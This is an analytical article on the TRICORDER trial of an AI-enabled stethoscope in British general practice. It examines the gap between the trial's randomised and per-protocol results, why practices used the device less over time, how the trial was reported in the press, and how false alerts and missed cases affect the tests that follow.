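Lumley accepts that the difference "could be a real benefit of the new device", but objects that the trial no longer provides randomised evidence for it. The evidence depends instead on how similar the researchers managed to make the two groups. He still thinks the analysis was worth publishing, and credits the researchers and The Lancet with putting the randomised comparison first in the paper.

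The investigators are more confident. In the abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues write that use of the device was "independently associated" with higher detection of all three conditions. "Independently" means that the association remained after they adjusted for other recorded characteristics, not that the device caused the extra diagnoses. Medcalf also uses the word "associated" but adds that the device performed well and that low uptake limited its effect. The Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* omits that word and states that the technology "detected these cardiovascular conditions faster and more frequently" when doctors used it as intended.

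"As intended" is a misleading description of this group. The protocol left use of the device to each clinician's discretion, so a GP who never used it was also following the protocol. A per-protocol analysis normally keeps the participants who followed the protocol, but this one selected patients according to whether their clinician had chosen to use the device.

Dannii Dougherty, head of clinical evidence at the National Heart Foundation of Australia, agrees with the investigators that low use matters. She told Hinze that the lack of an overall increase was "not necessarily because the technology failed", since many practices used the device infrequently or gave it up. She thinks the higher detection among matched patients suggests that the device can support diagnosis if it is easy to use and clinicians use it consistently. She also suggests aiming it at higher-risk patients. In Hinze's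 article, she does not address the possibility that clinicians were already doing this, which would explain some of the higher detection.

Pillay calls the per-protocol result "the real story" and writes that the device found disease in patients who would otherwise have gone undiagnosed until a crisis. The trial offers little support for this. If the device had prevented many such crises, fewer patients in the intervention practices should have been diagnosed in hospital, but the randomised comparison found no significant difference.

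### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Researchers can't measure a factor that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. The E-value is a common way to do this. For a ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For heart failure, that gives 2.33 + √(2.33 × 1.33), or about 4.1. Suppose the device had no effect at all. To produce a ratio of 2.33, a hidden factor would have to be at least 4.1 times as common among examined patients as among their matched controls, and would also have to make a diagnosis at least 4.1 times as likely. If one of these links is weaker than 4.1, the other must be stronger. The same calculation for the lower end of the interval shows what it would take to make the result statistically non-significant:

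| Condition | E-value for the ratio | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Valve disease | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The GP's own suspicion of heart failure is an obvious candidate for a hidden factor with a fourfold effect. If only one in 40 patients with suspected heart failure turned out to have it, 2.5% of them would be diagnosed, more than ten times the rate across the usual-care practices.

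Suppose GPs already suspected heart failure in 25% of the examined patients and 4% of the matched controls, and that suspicion made a diagnosis ten times as likely. The examined group would then have 2.4 times as many diagnoses as the controls, even if the device did nothing. These percentages are invented, but they aren't extreme for a comparison between people who had a heart examination and people who had any kind of appointment.

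The lower limits for heart failure and valve disease are weaker still. A hidden factor that roughly doubled both the chance of an examination and the chance of a diagnosis could make the heart failure result non-significant. The atrial fibrillation result is harder to explain this way, although an irregular pulse is a very strong reason both to record an ECG and to expect the diagnosis. The E-value covers only hidden differences between the groups, so it does not account for any bias from the half of patients who could not be linked.

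### Whether low use explains the randomised result

The investigators' explanation is that the device works but clinicians examined too few patients with it for the effect to appear across whole practices. This can be checked by calculating how many heart failure diagnoses the device should have added to the total if it more than doubled diagnoses in 12,725 patients. That number depends on how many of those patients would have been diagnosed anyway.

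For illustration, if 1% of the examined patients would have been diagnosed within the year without the device, that would be 127 people. If the device truly multiplied diagnoses by 2.33, it would add about 170 more, or roughly 13% of the 1,342 diagnoses in the intervention arm. The table repeats the calculation for a risk of 0.5%, the European rate for adults that Kelshiker and colleagues cite in the protocol, and for the average rate in the intervention practices. It also shows the results for a true ratio of 1.28, the lower end of the interval. All the figures treat each examination as a different patient.

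| Assumed yearly risk without the device | Extra diagnoses if the true ratio is 2.33 | Extra diagnoses if the true ratio is 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 169 (13% of the arm's total) | 36 (3%) |
| 0.5% | 85 (6%) | 18 (1%) |
| 0.19% (practice average) | 32 (2%) | 7 (0.5%) |

The upper limit of the randomised result was a 2% increase, or about 26 extra diagnoses. A true ratio of 2.33 would have added more than six times that many if the examined patients had a risk of 1%, and more than three times as many if their risk was 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, only about one trial in 500 would give a randomised result as low as the one observed. So if their risk was 0.5% or more, low use does not explain the missing diagnoses, and the device's true effect on these patients must have been smaller than 2.33. Selection is the most likely reason the per-protocol ratio was higher.

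If their risk was only average, low use explains much more. The device would then have added about 32 diagnoses, slightly above the upper limit, and about one trial in 40 would still give a result as low as the observed one. An average risk seems too low, because the examined patients were older and had more kidney disease and high blood pressure. But 1% may be too high. At that risk, the matched groups would have had about 64 and 148 diagnoses, and the heart failure interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 3.1 unless differences between practices widened it considerably. The published interval is about twice as wide. The number of diagnoses among the matched controls would largely establish what the risk was, but neither the abstract nor the public commentary gives it.

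The device may still have helped the patients examined with it. If their chance of a heart failure diagnosis was 0.5% without it and the device raised that chance by 28%, it would have added about 18 cases, too few for the randomised comparison to detect. Heavier use would not necessarily have produced a large effect, because clinicians presumably examined the patients they were most worried about first, and further examinations would increasingly involve people less likely to have disease.

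Many practices examined few patients with the device, but across the whole intervention arm clinicians used it more than twice as often as the trial plan had assumed.

### How the ratios became the headline

The last practice completed its 12 months in May 2025. At the end of August, Bächtiger presented the trial at the European Society of Cardiology's annual congress in Madrid, in a session on late-breaking trials of AI in cardiology. Lumley reports that Bächtiger presented the per-protocol analysis. He points out that the trial had already finished by then, and that only the choice of analysis differed between the talk and the later paper.

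The BBC's *AI stethoscope could detect major heart conditions in seconds*, which Patient Safety Learning dates to 30 August 2025, gave the three ratios but no randomised result. It described comparing patients from the 96 practices with the device to patients from the 109 without it, which makes the ratios sound like the main result of a randomised trial. It also reported that people "with heart failure" were 2.33 times more likely to have it detected, but the researchers had counted new diagnoses among everyone they compared, most of whom did not have heart failure. The BBC's version would be right only if heart failure was equally common in both groups, which the matching could not guarantee. The Guardian's wording, as Lumley quotes it, was more accurate because it compared examined patients with "similar patients who were not examined using the technology".

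In its press release of 9 September, Eko Health (2025) called TRICORDER one of the largest randomised evaluations of AI in routine care and gave the per-protocol ratios, specifying that they applied when clinicians used the device "as intended". A week later, Diagnostics World's *AI-Stethoscope Increases Cardiac Condition Diagnoses in Routine Care* (2025) left out that condition. It named the trial's two main endpoints but gave no result for either, and presented the ratios as "the findings". Galvin, in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, included warnings about false alerts and declining use, but wrongly described all 1.5 million people registered at the practices as having symptoms of heart failure.

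The Lancet paper made the randomised result public at the end of January 2026, but many headlines stayed positive. Lumley criticises The Lancet for promoting the study by saying that AI stethoscopes "show promise for improving diagnosis". Imperial used the same wording, although its announcement gave both results. *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), from the manufacturer Eko Health, repeated the three ratios as increases over "standard practice" and left out the randomised comparison. It quoted Peters, the trial's senior author, as saying that the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes", although the trial's only comparison of whole practice populations had found no increase in diagnoses.

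News agency copy then spread the ratios further and misattributed the research. NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases*, which came from a syndicated feed, credited "a team of Spanish researchers" and named Sergio Cinza-Sanjurjo of the University of Santiago de Compostela as the corresponding author. He is not one of the protocol's 16 authors, who all worked at British or American institutions. NDTV wrote that introducing the technology had "led to" more frequent detection, and mentioned only further down that overall heart failure detection was similar in the two arms.

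The National Herald's *AI-enabled stethoscopes may boost diagnosis of heart diseases* also named Cinza-Sanjurjo as the corresponding author. It reported the increase as compared "with standard care", but the trial had found no increase in that comparison. The same attribution appears in New Kerala's *AI Stethoscope Doubles Heart Disease Detection in Groundbreaking Trial*.

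## Why many practices used the device little or stopped

Clinicians in the 96 practices with the AI stethoscope recorded 12,725 examinations over 12 months, about 133 per practice and 13 per clinician. Pillay gives the example of a busy GP who sees 30 patients a day. That GP would see 13 patients in less than half a day.

The average number of examinations per clinician depends on whom the trial counted. In the Lancet abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues say 972 "clinical users" did the examinations, but Pillay describes the 972 as the staff trained to use the device. If some of them never made a recording, the rest averaged more than 13 examinations each.

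### How unevenly practices used it

Of the five practices that made 34% of the recordings, one made nearly a fifth of the total, according to Pillay. If "nearly a fifth" means 19%, the recordings divide roughly like this:

| Practices | Share of recordings | Recordings in the year | Per practice per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The busiest | 19% | 2,400 | 200 |
| The next four | 15% | 1,900 | 40 |
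| The other 91 | 66% | 8,400 | 8 |

The busiest practice made about ten recordings every working day. The 91 practices outside the top five averaged 92 recordings each in a year, about as many as the busiest practice made in two weeks. With about ten clinicians in each practice, 92 recordings is roughly nine per clinician for the year. The typical practice in this group probably made fewer, because a handful of fairly active practices would pull up the average.

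The other practices' average of 92 examinations is still more than the 60 a year that the team assumed when it planned the trial, but it covers only about 1.3% of an average practice's patients.

Pillay does not explain what the busiest practice did differently. It may have had one enthusiast, or it may have made the recording a routine part of certain check-ups. A health service that wanted to copy this practice could instruct others to adopt a routine, but it could not ensure that each had an enthusiast. The protocol allowed for interviews with frequent and infrequent users, which could help to settle the question.

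### 40% or 70%

Use also fell during the year. Pillay writes that nearly 40% of practices were no longer using the device by month 12. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, published after the team presented its results in August 2025, reported that 70% had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months.

The 40% and 70% figures probably measure different things. Forty per cent of 96 practices is about 38, and 70% is about 67. If the larger group includes the smaller, about 38 practices had stopped using the device, 29 still used it occasionally and 29 used it regularly. Euronews (2025) supports this reading, since it says the 70% had stopped using the device "regularly". National Health Executive reported the 70% as having stopped altogether, which contradicts Pillay's account.

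None of these reports defines "infrequently", so this way of reconciling them is likely but unconfirmed. The cut-off could be five recordings a month, the level below which the trial's interim review called for action. The 91 less active practices averaged about eight a month over the year. If their use was falling, many could easily have been below five by the end.

Knowing when use declined would help explain why. A practice that stopped within weeks probably had trouble with the phones or the signal, while one that gradually stopped over ten months had presumably got the device working and then found it not worth the effort. The abstract, as StatsChat quotes it, states only that use declined and that clinicians cited barriers in their workflow.

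### Where the extra work falls in a consultation

The 15 seconds that the protocol gives for the examination is the length of the recording. Pillay argues that the test no longer takes 15 seconds if there are two minutes of friction around it. The two minutes are his illustration, not a measurement, but they would take up a fifth of a ten-minute appointment, a common length in NHS general practice.

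The AI stethoscope takes more work to use than an ordinary one, partly because it needs a phone. To get a result from the algorithms, a GP must have their phone to hand, open the Eko app and check that it has connected to the stethoscope in that room. The trial's trainers had installed the app and paired the phones in advance, but a clinician who joined the practice later would have needed someone to do this for them.

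Health Innovation North East North Cumbria's *An Evaluation of an Eko Digital Stethoscope* (2024) describes some of the problems users can have with such a device. This NHS body lent 17 stethoscopes to GPs and other health workers for 10 to 12 weeks and then interviewed 14 people. The model was the Eko CORE, which does not record an ECG, and its AI features were unavailable in the UK. One paramedic said they had told a patient about the new stethoscope and then found that the app had signed itself out. One GP's battery ran out during a consultation. Others could not tell whether the device was on.

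However, half of those interviewed had no practical problems, and more than three quarters planned to keep using the device. The interviewees had volunteered to try it, mostly because they were interested in new technology. In TRICORDER, whole practices received the device, and some of their clinicians will have had no such interest.

The evaluation also shows the importance of habit. One GP put his old stethoscope away and used the digital one four or five times a day. At that rate, he would pass TRICORDER's average for a whole year in three days. Another warned that clinicians who use a device like this only now and then will forget about it. The TRICORDER team supplied the AI stethoscope as a replacement for the ordinary one, but the protocol did not require clinicians to give up their own. Those who kept theirs would have had to remember the AI stethoscope and fetch it for particular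 patients.

Pillay reports that clinicians also sometimes found it frustrating to capture a usable trace. The electrodes need contact with the skin, so a GP who might otherwise have listened briefly through a thin shirt has to ask the patient to undo it. For a frail, breathless patient in winter clothes, this can take longer than the recording. If the first attempt fails, the GP can reposition the device and wait another 15 seconds, or carry on without a result.

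Other AI tools have the same problem when staff collect the data during ordinary care. Jain and colleagues describe a study in two Australian general practices of software that looks for glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Only 277 of the 414 people recruited (67%) had images that the researchers could analyse.

The clinician then had to type the result from a phone into the patient's record on a computer, because the AI stethoscope didn't connect to the practices' record systems. Most patients don't have the conditions the algorithms look for, so much of this typing would have been to record negative results. Manual entry also hurt the research, because missing details kept the team from linking about half of the examined patients to their records.

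Pillay says the most-cited barrier was that the device did not fit the way clinicians already worked, and his main example is the missing connection to record systems. In Medcalf's announcement, Kelshiker also blames extra steps and poor integration with those systems for the decline in use at some practices. The Imperial Biomedical Research Centre puts more weight on training clinicians to use the device correctly. Training could help with poor signals, but GPs would still have to type in the results.

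The protocol allowed for remedies after the interim review, including connecting the device to the record system. Pillay implies that practices never got this connection, and the public accounts do not explain why. Linking a foreign company's cloud service to NHS patient records would have needed technical work and security approval, which would be hard to complete midway through a 12-month trial.

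Finally, the GP has to decide what to do about the result. A negative result in a patient who seems well needs little more than a note. If the result suggests a low ejection fraction, the GP must explain this to a patient who may have come about an unrelated problem, order a blood test and make sure somebody follows it up. The trial's guideline set out these steps on a sheet beside the device, but the GP still had to find time for them. About two thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, which may have discouraged some clinicians from using the device.

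### How rarely a clinician would see a success

Public accounts of the trial mainly attribute the decline in use to inconvenience. Use may also have declined because most clinicians would rarely have seen the device detect anything important.

Even if the examined patients had a 1% risk of a heart failure diagnosis without the device, and the device accounted for the whole per-protocol ratio of 2.33, it would have added only about 170 diagnoses, or one for every six clinicians. So for most clinicians, the device would not have led to any extra heart failure diagnoses during the year. It would also have helped detect some cases of atrial fibrillation and valve disease, but the public accounts don't give enough figures to estimate how many.

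A test can be worthwhile for a health system even if it rarely changes anything for the person doing it, as with cervical screening. But invitations, targets and payments keep screening programmes going, whereas TRICORDER left each clinician to decide whether the next examination was worth the effort. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues foresaw that setting no expectations about use might limit how long clinicians kept using the device. They accepted this partly because it made the trial more realistic, since people who feel watched may behave differently.

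The feedback sent to practices also gave them little incentive to use the device. The protocol's list of what the six-monthly emails would contain does not include a practice's own rate of use or a comparison with other practices. So a GP who had stopped using the device might never have learned that colleagues at other practices were making ten recordings a day.

### Record systems or payment

Clinicians ranked integration with electronic records above financial incentives when the team asked what would most increase use of the device. Pillay concludes that they wanted the device to stop getting in their way, rather than more pay for using it, but the ranking does not show this. Clinicians who put integration first may still think payment would help, and Pillay himself lists the lack of financial incentives among the barriers the investigators identified.

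Surveys also do not reliably show how people respond to money. Clinicians may be reluctant to say that payment would change how they examine patients, and many of those who used the device were probably employees who would not personally receive money paid to the practice. The public accounts do not give the number of clinicians who answered, or show whether those who had stopped using the device were as likely to reply as those who continued. The survey is good evidence that poor integration annoyed users, but measuring the effect of payment would require a trial that paid some practices and not others.

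The team studied use of the device further in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope in primary care* (2025), an Imperial College London presentation at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Madrid. Its subtitle describes it as a "utilisation and incentive characterisation" of TRICORDER, but the programme listing contains no results. In the trial protocol, the team also planned to give clinicians the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on how easy a product is to use, and to test which answers were associated with higher use. That analysis would be more informative than a ranking because it would compare clinicians' answers with how much they used the device.

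### The Mayo Clinic trial

The obvious comparison is with EAGLE, the American ECG trial from which the TRICORDER team took its estimate of clustering. EAGLE covered 120 care teams and 22,641 patients at the Mayo Clinic. Diagnoses of low ejection fraction rose from 1.6% to 2.1%, or about five more per 1,000 patients. Jain and colleagues report a larger effect among patients whose ECG the algorithm had flagged, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.91).

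*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* also reports that the two groups did not differ significantly in how many echocardiograms they used. The alerts may therefore have directed scans to patients more likely to need them, without adding many scans overall.

The algorithm analysed ECGs that clinicians had already ordered for other reasons, so nobody had to pick up a device, open an app or decide whether to test a patient. Pillay writes that uptake in that trial was near-complete because the AI "lived inside the workflow", whereas in TRICORDER the AI was separate from it.

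Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, spoke to 29 participating doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from ten of the teams. The alerts came by email instead of through the record system because of security, regulatory and technical obstacles. The full report was in the patient's record, but clinicians rarely opened it, and some could not remember where to find it. Those who neither ordered an echocardiogram nor gave a reason for declining received reminders, which irritated them and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with.

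The results also came at awkward times. An email about a patient who was not in the building could lead to an unplanned half-hour phone call. Some alerts concerned ECGs that a hospital department had ordered, and the primary care clinician didn't know who was supposed to act. One clinician began to disregard the alerts after several concerned patients with known heart disease. TRICORDER had an advantage in timing because the patient was sitting in front of the GP when the result appeared.

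The Mayo trial therefore had many obstacles too, but most came after the algorithm had produced its result, while much of the difficulty in TRICORDER came before. A clinician short of time in the Mayo trial could ignore an alert and might still act on the reminder, whereas a GP short of time in TRICORDER made no recording, so there was no result to follow up with a reminder. "Near-complete uptake" fairly describes how many ECGs the algorithm could analyse, but not how clinicians responded. Barry and colleagues chose the five teams that had followed the recommendations most often and the five that had followed them least.

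The Mayo interviews showed no prominent differences between the complaints of clinicians who followed the algorithm's advice and those who didn't. The complaints in TRICORDER's survey may therefore not explain why some practices stopped using the device. But the Mayo interviews were few, and they concerned whether clinicians acted on a result, not whether they ran the test.

Barry and colleagues also found that enthusiastic leaders had raised expectations too high, and that some clinicians were disappointed by how few positive results they saw. TRICORDER's clinicians may have felt the same, since each could expect to find a new case only rarely.

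The contrast between the trials is suggestive, but delivery was far from the only difference:

| | Mayo Clinic trial | TRICORDER |
|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | Those who had an ECG | Everyone registered at the practice |
| Signal | Hospital-type ECG | One-lead ECG and heart sounds |
| Diagnosis counted | Low ejection fraction | Any heart failure |
| Rate without the algorithm | 1.6% | 0.23% |
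| Next step after a positive result | Clinician considers an echocardiogram | GP orders a blood test, then refers |

People who have an ECG usually have symptoms or a known risk, so disease was more common in the group the Mayo algorithm tested. The Mayo clinicians could also order the decisive scan themselves, whereas an NHS GP would normally need a blood test result and then a specialist appointment, and a patient could drop out at either point. These differences could have produced a smaller effect in TRICORDER than in the Mayo trial even if TRICORDER's practices had made every recording automatically. The comparison supports the idea that automatic testing avoids one large cause of failure, but it cannot show how much of TRICORDER's result that cause explains. A trial that gave every practice the same stethoscope, but connected it to the record system in only half of them, would give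 a much better estimate.

### Other AI tools in general practice

Much of the commentary on TRICORDER attributes its result to poor implementation. The summary of Nature Medicine's *AI stethoscope trial highlights the perils of implementation gaps* cites low uptake and workflow problems. Peters, the trial's senior author, told Medcalf that too many effective innovations never reach routine care. Pillay calls the gap between the device's potential and its results "almost entirely an implementation problem", and argues that funders pay for algorithms and accuracy studies but almost never for research on how a busy GP would use them.

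The ten studies of AI tools that Jain and colleagues reviewed partly support this view. In a trial of software that helps physiotherapists treat muscle and joint pain by finding similar past cases, clinicians did not use the tool as planned and mostly used it to confirm what they already did. A study of software for urinary tract infections found that treatment success rose from 75% to 80% overall, and to 83% among clinicians confirmed to have used it. TRICORDER found a similar pattern, and both findings have the same weakness, because the clinicians who chose to use the tool may have differed from the rest. The infection study was not randomised, and the reviewers judged it to be at serious risk of bias.

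The review also includes a trial of software for childhood asthma that seems to have saved clinicians work. By their own estimates, the 28 clinicians who responded, out of 42 asked, needed 3.5 minutes to review a patient's records with the software and 11.3 minutes without it. Clinicians have a reason to keep using a tool that shortens a task they already have to do, whereas the AI stethoscope mostly gave them a new task.

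Integrating a tool with patients' electronic records does not guarantee that it will change their care. One trial used these records to predict who was at risk of HIV and prompted clinicians to discuss preventive medication. With the prompts, 6% of patients started preventive care, compared with 4.5% without them, a difference that chance could explain (hazard ratio 1.32, confidence interval 0.84 to 2.10). The prompts worked better for clinicians who already looked after people with HIV. The dementia software that failed to raise diagnoses when used alone also drew its data from the record, so nobody had to make a recording or copy anything out. Connecting the AI stethoscope to the record system would have removed the complaint clinicians ranked highest, but these trials suggest that diagnoses might still not have risen.

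TRICORDER is therefore fairly typical in its disappointing overall result and low use, though its team tracked use more closely than is typical. Jain and colleagues found that most of the ten studies measured uptake incompletely, and that they could not tell whether the disappointing results came from low uptake or from other causes, such as an algorithm that suited a different group of patients. They also point out that clinicians are sometimes right to ignore an AI tool, because the patient may have a more urgent illness, may not want further tests, or may already be under a specialist's care. The reviewers want future trials to record such reasons alongside the rate of use.

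## False alerts, missed cases and the tests that follow

About two-thirds of the patients whom the AI stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. Galvin reported this after the team's August 2025 presentation, and said doctors had ruled out heart failure with blood tests or heart scans. The positive predictive value was therefore about 33%.

Some reports gave 67% as the false-positive rate, but that is roughly the share of alerts that were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom a test wrongly flags, which is 20% at the launch figures of 91% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If 10% of patients have the condition, testing 1,000 patients would produce about 180 false alerts and 91 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the alerts would be wrong. A false-positive rate of 67% would produce about 600 false alerts.

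Galvin's phrase "apparent oversensitivity" is misleading too, because false alerts come from limited specificity.

### Why the researchers advise against routine checks

With the launch figures, 1,000 examinations would give these results:

| People with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 91 | 180 | 34% |
| 50 (5%) | 46 | 190 | 19% |
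| 20 (2%) | 18 | 196 | 8% |

The number of false alerts barely changes from row to row, while the number of correct ones falls by four-fifths. O'Hare puts the share of the UK population with heart failure at 2%, and many of those people already have a diagnosis. Checking everyone on a practice's list for undiagnosed heart failure would therefore give a smaller share of correct alerts than the bottom row. The cardiologist John Mandrola (2026) makes the same point about TRICORDER in *Jan 30, 2026 This Week in Cardiology Podcast*, saying that when about 1% of people have a condition, even a test with a specificity above 95% gives mostly false positives.

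This explains the researchers' advice, reported by Digital Health, to use the device only in patients with symptoms of suspected heart problems. But an alert is most likely to add a diagnosis in someone nobody suspected of having heart failure, and the advice excludes most of those people. The main exceptions are patients whose breathlessness the GP has attributed to something else.

### From the alert to the scan

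If the algorithm flags a patient whom the GP did not suspect of having heart failure, the GP orders an NT-proBNP test under the trial's guideline and refers the patient urgently if the level is above 400. In *Natriuretic peptide testing and heart failure diagnosis in primary care*, Taylor, Ordóñez-Mena and colleagues (2022) measured the test's accuracy in English general practice. Among 155,347 people aged 45 or over, a level of at least 400 had a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 80.3% for a heart failure diagnosis within six months.

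Combining these figures with the launch figures gives a rough estimate of the work that follows 1,000 examinations:

| Share with heart failure | Blood tests | Scans | Cases confirmed | Blood tests per case | Scans per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 271 | 110 | 74 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 236 | 75 | 37 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 214 | 53 | 15 | 14 | 3.6 |

Most of the extra work is blood tests, because the blood test rules out about four in five of the false alerts before anyone books a scan. The real number of scans would probably be higher than calculated, because the calculation assumes that errors in the two tests are unrelated, and some conditions can cause false positives on both. Atrial fibrillation, for example, made false alerts more common in the American study by Guo and colleagues, and it can also raise NT-proBNP.

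The blood test also misses some patients whom the algorithm correctly flagged. In the top row, 17 of these 91 patients would have a level below 400, and under the guideline they would return to usual care if the GP had not already suspected heart failure. If the trial team counted them as not having heart failure, the "two-thirds" includes some correct alerts.

When the GP does suspect heart failure, an alert adds no blood tests, but it can get the patient an earlier appointment. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 of whom have heart failure, about 74 would have a level above 2,000 and be due an urgent appointment, based on Taylor's figures. Another 185 would be due a routine one. The guideline makes a routine referral urgent if the algorithm has flagged the patient. At the launch accuracy, that would apply to 67 of the 185, raising the number of urgent appointments from about 74 to 141.

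Of those 67 patients, 39 would have heart failure, and only 4 cases would remain among the 118 waiting for a routine appointment. This sorting is efficient if the clinic can see 141 people within two weeks. Otherwise, some patients with very high blood test results will wait longer. These figures are based on the assumption that every case is the type the algorithm is designed to detect, so the sorting would be less accurate in practice.

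Under the guideline, GPs should also start low-dose heart failure drugs before the scan if the blood test supports the alert. In the top row of the table, they would offer treatment to 110 people, about 35 of whom do not have heart failure. Some of those without heart failure would have had a reason to take such drugs anyway, since 59% of the people Taylor's team studied had high blood pressure.

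### The ordinary yield of the same tests

GPs who order natriuretic peptide tests without an AI stethoscope also test many people who don't have heart failure. Of the 229,580 patients in the full study by Taylor and colleagues, which included an older version of the test, 9.2% were diagnosed with heart failure within six months, or about one case for every 11 blood tests. Of the patients whose NT-proBNP was high enough for referral under the NICE guideline, 30% were diagnosed.

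A positive predictive value of one third is therefore about normal for a first test in this pathway. *NT-proBNP testing for heart failure diagnosis in people with atrial fibrillation* gives two reasons why doctors tolerate so many false positives from the blood test. The test is meant to rule out heart failure, so missing a case matters more than a false alarm, and patients with a raised level go on to specialist tests that confirm or exclude the diagnosis. The first reason does not apply to the AI stethoscope, which is much less reliable at ruling out heart failure.

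Taylor's team also calculated that adopting the European Society of Cardiology's referral threshold of 125, which is lower than NICE's, would mean assessing about 20 more patients for each additional diagnosis. The estimate of two to four scans per case for the AI stethoscope looks low by comparison, but it relies on the accuracy reported at launch and leaves out the time clinicians spend on the stethoscope examinations.

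A raised natriuretic peptide level on a blood test does not always lead to a scan either. Vermeer, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Action on elevated natriuretic peptide in primary care*, followed 902 Dutch patients with a raised level for three months and compared those their GPs referred for an echocardiogram with those they did not. If British GPs also leave some patients unreferred, AI alerts would lead to fewer scans and fewer confirmed cases than the table suggests.

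The TRICORDER team has not published how many flagged patients had a blood test, a referral or a scan, how long they waited, or what the follow-up cost. It should have much of this information, because the protocol by Kelshiker and colleagues said that emails to practices would include referral figures and that the six-month review would include data on diagnostic tests. Without the counts, nobody can tell whether the alerts added to the queue for scans. They did not necessarily do so, since *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that the use of echocardiograms did not differ significantly between the groups in the Mayo Clinic trial.

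The researchers acknowledged that false alerts could cause unnecessary anxiety, but the public accounts contain no measurement of it. The usual wait for a diagnosis suggests how long that anxiety could last. Among patients diagnosed with heart failure, Taylor and colleagues found a median of 26 days between the blood test and the diagnosis, and 38% waited six weeks or more. Someone with a false alert and a raised blood test result could wait just as long to learn that their heart is pumping normally, though someone with a low result would usually have an answer much sooner.

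### How many cases the algorithm missed

The two-thirds figure does not cover patients whom the algorithm wrongly cleared. The only public figure for these missed cases comes from a StatsChat comment by Florian Klinglmueller, who puts sensitivity in the paper's secondary analyses at 20% to 40% and specificity above 90%. Klinglmueller could not find how the team had decided who really had a disease, and does not specify whether the sensitivity range covers heart failure alone or all three conditions. If it applies to heart failure, the AI stethoscope missed at least six in ten cases.

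No better public source confirms or contradicts this. The Lancet abstract by Kelshiker and colleagues lists the device's "performance characteristics" as a secondary endpoint but includes no values. In Medcalf's announcement, Bächtiger says that the algorithms "performed well" but gives no number. An Imperial speaker presented a separate study of accuracy in primary care in August 2025, but the programme entry, the European Society of Cardiology's *Detection of heart failure with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope in primary care* (2025), contains no results.

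A low sensitivity would not conflict with the reported predictive value. Very different tests can produce alerts that are right one time in three, depending on how many of the patients have the disease. The table treats each of the 12,725 examinations as a different patient:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share with heart failure for one alert in three to be right | Cases among those examined | Cases missed |
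|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 80% | 10% | 1,260 | 113 |
| 30% | 95% | 8% | 980 | 685 |
| 30% | 99% | 2% | 210 | 146 |

The top row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the trial if the cases were new. The 96 practices together made only 1,342 new heart failure diagnoses, and clinicians used the device on fewer than 2% of the practices' patients. The second row has a similar problem. Perhaps many of the correctly flagged patients already had a heart failure diagnosis, so the GP learned nothing new from the alert. Or the one-third figure may cover only flagged patients who were then tested, a group in which disease would be more common. The bottom row needs neither explanation, but it assumes a specificity far higher than any earlier accuracy study of this algorithm found.

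### Why the reference diagnosis matters

In the earlier accuracy studies, every patient had an echocardiogram. In TRICORDER, most patients with a negative result had no reason to get one, so the team may have relied on coded diagnoses instead. That would change the measured sensitivity even if the algorithm worked as before.

The main reason is that the codes rarely distinguish the types of heart failure. Suppose 63 of 100 patients with heart failure have a reduced ejection fraction. At the accuracy Guo and colleagues found, the algorithm would flag 49 of them. It would also flag about 8 of the other 37, the same rate as for anyone else with an ejection fraction above 40%. Its sensitivity for all heart failure would then be 57%, compared with 77.5% for the reduced type alone. Counting failed recordings as negative results would lower it to about 49%.

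Other factors would be needed to explain a sensitivity of 40% or less. Some patients may have developed heart failure months after a correct negative result. If the team included people with an older diagnosis, treatment may have restored some of their ejection fractions, so a "normal" result would be correct even though their records still list heart failure. Hurried recordings could also have made the algorithm less accurate. A stricter threshold in the version the practices used could explain both the sensitivity and the specificity in Klinglmueller's figures, because raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and increases specificity.

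Coded diagnoses can also make a test look more sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 examined patients have heart failure and the algorithm flags 50 of them. An alert prompts a blood test, so 40 of those 50 receive a diagnosis. Only 10 of the other 50 do, because no alert prompts a test. The records then contain 50 cases, 40 of which the algorithm flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 80% when it is 50%. Taylor and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own study, where undiagnosed patients would inflate the apparent sensitivity of the blood test. The AI stethoscope's true sensitivity in the trial could therefore be lower than the published figure.

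According to Mandrola, 49% of examinations had the patient identifiers needed to link them to records. Any figures in the paper probably cover only those examinations.

### What a false all-clear could do

If clinicians follow the trial's guideline, a false "normal" result should do almost no harm, because patients with suspected heart failure still have the blood test and other patients receive usual care.

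The danger is that a GP departs from the guideline and skips the blood test because the app has reported a normal ejection fraction. If, as before, 10% of the patients have heart failure, 63% of those cases involve a reduced ejection fraction and the algorithm is as accurate as Guo and colleagues found, a "normal" result would lower the chance of heart failure from 10% to about 6%. In Taylor's study, where heart failure was about as common, an NT-proBNP level below 400 lowered the chance to 2.3%. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%, a "normal" result from the app would still leave the chance at nearly 8%.

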